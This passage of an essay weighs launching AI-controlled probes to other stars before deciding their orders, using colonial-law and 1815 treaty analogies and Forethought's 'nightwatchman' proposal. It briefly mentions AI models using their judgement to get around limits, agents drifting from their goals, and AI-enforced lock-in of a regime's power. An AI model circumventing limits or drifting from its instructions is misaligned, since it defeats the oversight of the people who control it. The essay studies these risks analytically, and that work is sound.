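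Spain also came to tolerate disobedience. Under a formula from medieval Castilian law, *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but do not comply"), an official in the Americas could ceremonially accept a royal order, suspend it, and write back to explain why it would do harm. In theory the king could not want an injustice, so an unjust order had to be based on bad information.

The New Laws of 1542 tested this. They were meant to protect indigenous people by limiting settlers' rights to indigenous labour and tribute. In Mexico, officials suspended the most disputed parts and appealed to the Crown, which soon withdrew some of them. In Peru, the viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcing the laws. The settlers rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro and killed him in 1546.

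Suspending the laws kept the peace in Mexico, but it also protected people who profited from the abuse the laws were meant to limit. This is an uncomfortable precedent for sending moral progress to distant places. The plan tries to avoid this problem by leaving those places empty, so that nobody there has an interest in the old rules. This works as long as the seeds' AI hasn't acquired interests of its own, such as finishing a project or keeping a factory running.

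A seed might still need the right to suspend an order. Home could tell it to take apart a moon without knowing there is life under the ice. Home could allow a suspension only if it leaves the place as it is and the seed reports why it stopped. At 1,000 light-years, the seed would wait 2,000 years for an answer, but that delay is much easier to accept than the loss of the only other living world anyone has found.

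### Peace that arrived late

British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the fighting was to stop only once both governments had ratified it, and the United States did so in February 1815. On 8 January, before news of the treaty had crossed the Atlantic, a British army attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The war was still on, though people often say it had ended, and both armies were following valid orders that their governments were about to replace.

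The negotiators had expected news to travel slowly, so for ships captured at sea the treaty set deadlines that depended on distance, from 12 days after ratification along much of the North American coast to 120 days in the most remote waters. Home could likewise give each seed a date for changing its behaviour, based on when the message should reach its star. This would be simpler than in 1815, because signals that two rivals send from the same planet on the same day reach the same star on the same day.

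But a recipient may not believe a message even if it arrives on time. On 30 June 1815, after even the longest deadline had passed, the American warship *Peacock* met the British brig *Nautilus* near Java. The British commander said the war was over. The American captain suspected a trick and demanded that the commander lower his flag as proof. When he refused, the *Peacock* opened fire and killed several of his crew. A signed message from the American captain's own government could have prevented this. Seeds that belong to rivals would need the same kind of proof before they stood down.

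### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

For AI agents, spacecraft and colonies alike, much of the trouble came when something changed. Rosetta's computer restarted as the craft came out of hibernation, and Voyager 2 lost contact after it received new commands. The newer AI agents held their goal under steady pressure, but some failed when the goal changed or when they took over another agent's work. Peru's settlers rebelled when the Crown sent new laws. Voyager 1's memory fault is an exception, since it appeared during routine operation.

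This is partly good news for the plan, because engineers can rehearse a change of orders, though they can't rehearse the wait. Before launch, they could give a seed's AI a false history of any length, deliver the instructions and see what it does, thousands of times. They would have to make sure the AI couldn't tell the rehearsals from the real change of orders.

The evidence is mixed on how much judgement a seed should have. Mexico's officials avoided a revolt because they could set an order aside, and engineers saved Voyager 1 by devising a fix that was not in any stored routine. But Anthropic's models used their judgement to get around limits. Letting a seed use its judgement only to hold back would avoid that danger. However, the trading agents failed most often by leaving things as they were, and such a seed might find a reason to suspend every order it received.

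## What is already decided when the seeds leave

Before launch, a seed's makers have to decide how far it may use its own judgement. The plan postpones deciding what the stars should be used for, but the launch settles who will decide, and some of what a seed does while it waits will last whatever they choose. Launching involves at least six decisions, and a later message from home can undo only some of them.

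| Decided at launch | What a later message can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send instructions | Let the key holders pass their authority to others | Give authority to anyone the key holders refuse |
| What counts as a valid message | Add new keys and formats, if the seeds' rules allow it | Convey anything the seeds can't read or may not accept |
| What seeds may never do | Add prohibitions | Lift one that home made permanent |
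| The default rule | Replace the rule before it takes effect | Stop a rule that has already run its course |
| Which places seeds claim, and for whom | Give stars away | Make up for the time when others had no access |
| What seeds build or destroy while waiting | Halt the work and dismantle machinery | Restore a moon that a factory has mined |

Every change in the middle column needs a valid message, so control of the keys matters more than anything else in the table. Suppose five institutions share the power to sign, and three must agree on each message. Three hundred years later, people who had no say at the launch demand one. On Earth, excluded groups have often won the vote through strikes, protests and revolts that made a country hard to run without them, but none of these would affect a seed. Unless the newcomers persuade or capture three of the five institutions, the seeds will keep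 following instructions from the existing key holders.

How much a seed physically changes a star system depends on its grade. A marker adds one craft and perhaps a few microbes. An outpost uses up part of an asteroid. People at home could order it to dismantle its receiver, but it could not receive any orders after that. A factory may consume whole moons. It could also influence the debate at home, because people who own a finished power station at every star may find it harder to choose wilderness.

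### How long a chain of command could last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought summarises, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the future becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Values become locked in worldwide when powerful actors hold only a few of the values they might once have held and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

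By this definition, a launch can lock in values before home sends any orders. Suppose that before launch, 100 moral outlooks have a real chance of shaping the galaxies, and that afterwards only those the key holders might come to accept still do. If 90 remain, the launch has locked in little, but if one sect holds the keys and only three remain, it has locked in nearly everything. Forethought adds that rulers may be able to change their society but never do it. Values can therefore stay fixed even if the seeds would accept any instructions, because their owners may never reconsider.

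*AGI and Lock-in* also explains how an institution run by AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly any intellectual work) could keep its goals almost indefinitely.

1. Its founders write a constitution and train an AI to understand it and to want to enforce it.
2. They give the AI enough power to do so.
3. They store copies of the AI in several places, so that no accident destroys them all.
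4. As the working AIs learn and change, the founders' successors reload the original and have it check whether the others still follow the constitution.

Forethought compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless an outside force stopped it.

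A seed could use the same method to stay dormant, by waking its original AI now and then to inspect the current one. The inspector would have to be robust, because it would be reading the record of an AI that may have drifted. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, fresh models picked up bad habits from the record of a drifted agent.

If the method works, it preserves obedience to whoever holds the keys, whether that is a parliament or a dictator. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He could rule distant stars through seeds with only the keys and machines that keep obeying.

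Leaders can also use temporary power to extend their rule. Forethought describes leaders who are secure for ten years, use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such terms add up to more than 10,000 years. If each extension succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. At the same success rate, a regime that could extend its rule by only ten years at a time would have about one chance in 23,000. Seeds could help with the later extensions, because a regime that already controls the stars has less to fear from outsiders.

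### An overseer on every probe

Forethought's proposal of August 2026 tries to lock in as little as possible. It takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. On Earth, such a government can punish crimes after they happen. Forethought argues that between galaxies, news of a conquest might take millions of years to spread, and the neighbours would probably rather strengthen their own defences than punish the conqueror. Each settled system therefore needs its own enforcer in place before anyone breaks a rule.

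The enforcer would guard against three things that one rogue system could do: seize resources in a wasteful race, destroy everything within reach, or create suffering on an enormous scale. A rogue system might destroy everything by setting off vacuum decay, and Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that somebody could do this on purpose. Even if each system is very unlikely to go wrong, some would almost certainly do so across billions of slowly diverging galaxies.

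Under the proposal, every probe that leaves the solar system must carry a "nightwatchman", an AI far more capable than any human. The nightwatchman keeps a decisive military advantage over the colony that the probe founds, which may require it to monitor new industry and any advanced AI the colonists build. It allows further probes to leave only if they carry a copy of it and follow the rules against racing. It blocks whatever the code prohibits and otherwise leaves people to govern themselves.

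The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some of his resources to pure happiness if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for more than two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check on Andy at once. It might also collect taxes for shared projects, though Forethought is less sure about that.

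"Legitimate authorities" would send updates. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would change its policy. Forethought doubts that such discoveries would require many updates, because science should be far advanced before the probes leave.

The idea appears in passing in a space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. As Forethought quotes it, the supplement suggests putting such an AI on every colonising probe to stop colonies from seizing what belongs to others. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar AI much closer to Earth, as the central part of a treaty between the United States and China.

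Forethought admits that its plan would be a lock-in event, but thinks it may involve close to the least lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. By comparison, it says, filling the universe with one kind of happy matter would end diversity, and letting a wise AI make every important decision would end freedom. It accepts that the surveillance would make the future worse for some people. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

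It also warns that identical nightwatchmen would all share any bug, and each would be strong enough to overpower the colony around it. Varying the designs has the same trade-off as for seeds, since a single flawed design could let a colony go rogue. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. With one nightwatchman at each of 100 billion stars in our galaxy alone, each would need a lifetime chance of failure far below one in 100 billion.

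The nightwatchmen might be able to switch themselves off once people have settled every star they can reach and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. But nobody would be left to prevent suffering inside each galaxy.

Writing even a narrow code requires some of the moral work that launching seeds early is supposed to postpone. The *AI 2040* supplement acknowledges that advanced AI may need to reflect a good deal to say exactly what a ban on torture covers. A reader asked why AIs that could settle that question wouldn't also be asked to settle the rest of moral philosophy before anyone divided up the cosmos. One of the scenario's creators replied that using them for nearly everything was basically the right move, but that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

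### Probes first, enforcers later

Forethought warns that sending probes first and nightwatchmen afterwards would be imprudent, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a late enforcer. Suppose a factory seed goes wrong when it reaches its star, and an enforcer follows 50 years behind. If the seed's industry doubled every year and had enough material, it would have grown about a quadrillion-fold by the time the enforcer arrived.

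This warning is a serious problem for the plan to send a capable machine first and its values later. A message from home can't make a disobedient seed obey. The senders can therefore postpone its instructions, but its restraint has to be on board and working from the start.

Forethought exempts probes that fly very slowly or can't copy themselves. It would require a nightwatchman on the first probe that could win a space race if it chose to, or set off a galactic-scale disaster, but it doesn't know how capable such a probe would have to be. A simple marker wouldn't need a nightwatchman, and a factory clearly would. An outpost that can build up its industry when threatened probably would too, even if it never expects to use that ability.

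A seed's code could be much shorter than a nightwatchman's. Nobody lives at the seed's star, so the code needs no rules about taxes, contracts or surveillance of citizens. It might only have to forbid the seed from building beyond a fixed allowance, launching copies without permission, attempting dangerous physics or creating minds. People who disagree about almost everything else might accept such a list. *Carving up the future*, a forum post about hasty agreements, likewise suggests starting with what nearly everyone would rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators, one stagnant culture everywhere, and minds built to lie about whether they are suffering.

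But the seed's own AI might be a mind. Forethought expects far too little thought to go into decisions about the rights of digital beings, partly because companies will want to keep owning them. If the AI on a seed can suffer, launching it may condemn it to thousands of years alone at a star. Those at home could apologise or release it from its duties, but they couldn't give it those years back. This is another reason to keep the AI switched off whenever simpler machinery can do the job.

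### Rules that are too easy or too hard to change

Forethought describes a dilemma over updates, in which strict rules block moral progress and loose ones make tampering easier. The dilemma applies equally to the rules on who may instruct a seed.

People may also be worst at judging which rules should be permanent. The US Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. That protection had an end date, and a ban took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed one. If the framers had been able to build the clause into machines 1,000 light-years away, with no end date, descendants who regretted it could not have changed it.

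Home might guard against capture by requiring a delay as well as signatures. Seeds could ignore any change to their basic rules unless home repeated the order 100 years later. If a hostile faction has a 30 per cent chance of losing power in each decade, it has less than a 3 per cent chance of still being in power to send the second message. But a regime that has reached lock-in escape velocity would easily last long enough to repeat the order, while an open society might well change its mind within the century.

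Another option is to let rules expire. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. It also gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network and began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and the new agreements came into force four years after that. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Countries that can't launch their own seeds might similarly accept a provisional claim on the stars, even if they would oppose a permanent one.

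A seed's rules have to lapse into something safe, such as dormancy with no defences, because there may be nobody there to write new ones, as there is when a law lapses on Earth, and the seed would otherwise be a powerful machine without rules. Forethought suggests that a commitment could also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. This would suit fast-thinking minds at home, who might get through a lifetime of argument in a day. It would work badly for seeds, because a seed with its AI switched off does hardly any computing, so its "temporary" rules could last almost for ever.

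### One message or many

Home could send a single set of instructions, after which the seeds would discard their public keys and accept nothing more. From then on, nobody could gain anything by capturing home or stealing its keys. Home could also shut down its transmitters once the last seed had received the message. Or it could keep sending corrections, as with Stone's central updates, in case it learned something new or had made a mistake.

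Suppose a hostile faction has a 0.5 per cent chance per century of gaining control of the keys. If home sends one message after 1,000 years and then gives up its authority, the total risk is about 5 per cent. If the seeds keep accepting updates until year 10,000, it is about 39 per cent. The later updates are worth that added risk only if they are likely enough to correct a very serious mistake. They might be, because a single message has to be right the first time, and Christiano thought that deliberation might not finish before the end of the universe.

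The choice becomes easier if home doesn't release everything at once. The *AI 2040* supplement suggests distributing 10 per cent of space resources at first, 10 per cent a century later, 10 per cent a millennium later and so on. A home civilization could release permission to build in the same way, with a first message that lets the seeds use a tenth of what they hold. If that message was a mistake, the other nine tenths would still be untouched, as long as the senders were willing to admit the mistake.

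Updates also become harder to justify once people live around the star, because a correction that would have changed only a plan in an empty system is now an order from a distant government they never chose. Home could promise in its first message that authority over each star will pass to its inhabitants, with at most a narrow code like the nightwatchman's left in force. The seeds could then refuse later orders from home to take the star back.

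### Who the stars belong to

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main law on the subject, bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It sets no limit on distance, so its plain wording covers other stars. Sending a seed to secure a star for one country would therefore break the treaty.

Other articles also create problems. Countries must explore and use space for the benefit of all. They must also allow free access to every part of a celestial body, so a seed could not turn visitors away. They may not build military bases or fortifications there, which rules out most of an outpost's defences. Each government must continuously supervise its companies' activities, but news of a breach 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to reach it.

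The treaty does let owners keep what they launch and what they build on a celestial body, so Home could own a receiver on an asteroid without owning the asteroid. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan go further and let companies own the resources they extract. By that reasoning, a factory seed could take apart an entire asteroid without claiming it. A country could also withdraw from the treaty with one year's notice, long before its seeds reached any star.

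Nobody is close to agreeing on better rules. Transcripts of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, in 2026, show a working group still drafting recommended principles for the use of space resources, with up to six more meetings planned from late September. The Czech Republic told the session that non-appropriation and benefit sharing must stay central, while another delegation said the world needs no further binding agreements on the fundamental issues. As a small step that might meet little resistance, Forethought suggests that new space laws could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement.

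Dividing the stars at launch would have a precedent. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. *Carving up the future* points out that the two countries had no maps of the lands in question, and that Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. The people who lived there had no say, and neither did France and England, which later ignored the line. If a few countries divide the stars at launch, the others will have as little reason to respect the result.

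People at home could instead use the seeds to secure the stars in trust for everyone, then send a later message specifying the shares. This would be one of the plan's advantages, because it separates claiming the stars from dividing them. But the trustees would still be in control and could decide to keep everything.

The shares themselves are hard to design. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims to space resources and may sell them, so those who were rich before advanced AI end up with far more of the cosmos. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a forum post, compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people got shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. The stakes would be higher in space, because a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as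 one and so could keep their owner alive about a thousand times as long.

The post proposes making the shares impossible to sell, or allocating only the stars within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later civic process. If stars were evenly spread, the next shell would hold seven times as many as the first region and the one after it 19 times as many, so nearly all the stars would remain unallocated. Seeds could guard the outer shells in the meantime.

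Readers of the post pointed out that people could make copies of themselves to claim more shares. A long reflection period makes this worse. If a group starts with 1 per cent of the population and doubles every 25 years while everyone else's numbers stay the same, it makes up 91 per cent after 250 years. If home counts people when it sends the message, it rewards such groups, and if it counts them at launch, it leaves out everyone born later. The post's author would count all the copies of one person as a single claimant, which would stop people from gaining shares by copying themselves but not by having large families.

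Some people doubt that property rights in galaxies will survive the arrival of advanced AI. A participant in the discussion of *On owning galaxies* argued that they might, because an AI may follow its developer's specification instead of redistributing wealth for the good of all. Ownership of a star claimed by a seed likewise depends on what the machine guarding it has been instructed to respect.

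### Places that should perhaps stay empty

A seed may claim a system that already has life. The treaty requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies, and home could add a rule that a seed which finds life must withdraw, report and touch nothing more. But no message could remove microbes that had already spread from the craft. Home would do better to have the seed survey a system from far out before landing anywhere.

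In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom recommends humility because humanity is probably not alone, and powerful civilizations or other beings may already have preferences and agreements that prevail across the cosmos. If he is right, claiming every reachable galaxy before learning whether such agreements exist would be a bad start to humanity's relations with those beings. Unless the seeds had orders to give way to anyone already there, they would carry out that claim even if people at home changed their minds a century later.

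Even a lifeless system may be worth leaving alone. Forethought asks how many star systems people should keep as nature reserves but doesn't answer. A marker would spoil a reserve the least, but its arrival would still be a loss to anyone who values a place because nobody has touched it.

The usual reply is that if careful people hold back, the stars may go to people who gave the matter less thought. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab a resource holds it indefinitely. Even if all life on Earth died out, the stars might not stay empty, since Forethought puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent.

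This reply has some force, but every group that wants to launch can use it, because each tends to think its rivals are the careless ones. It also gives home a reason only to keep others out of a star system, not to start mining there. An outpost that kept everyone out, including its owner, would be enough for that.
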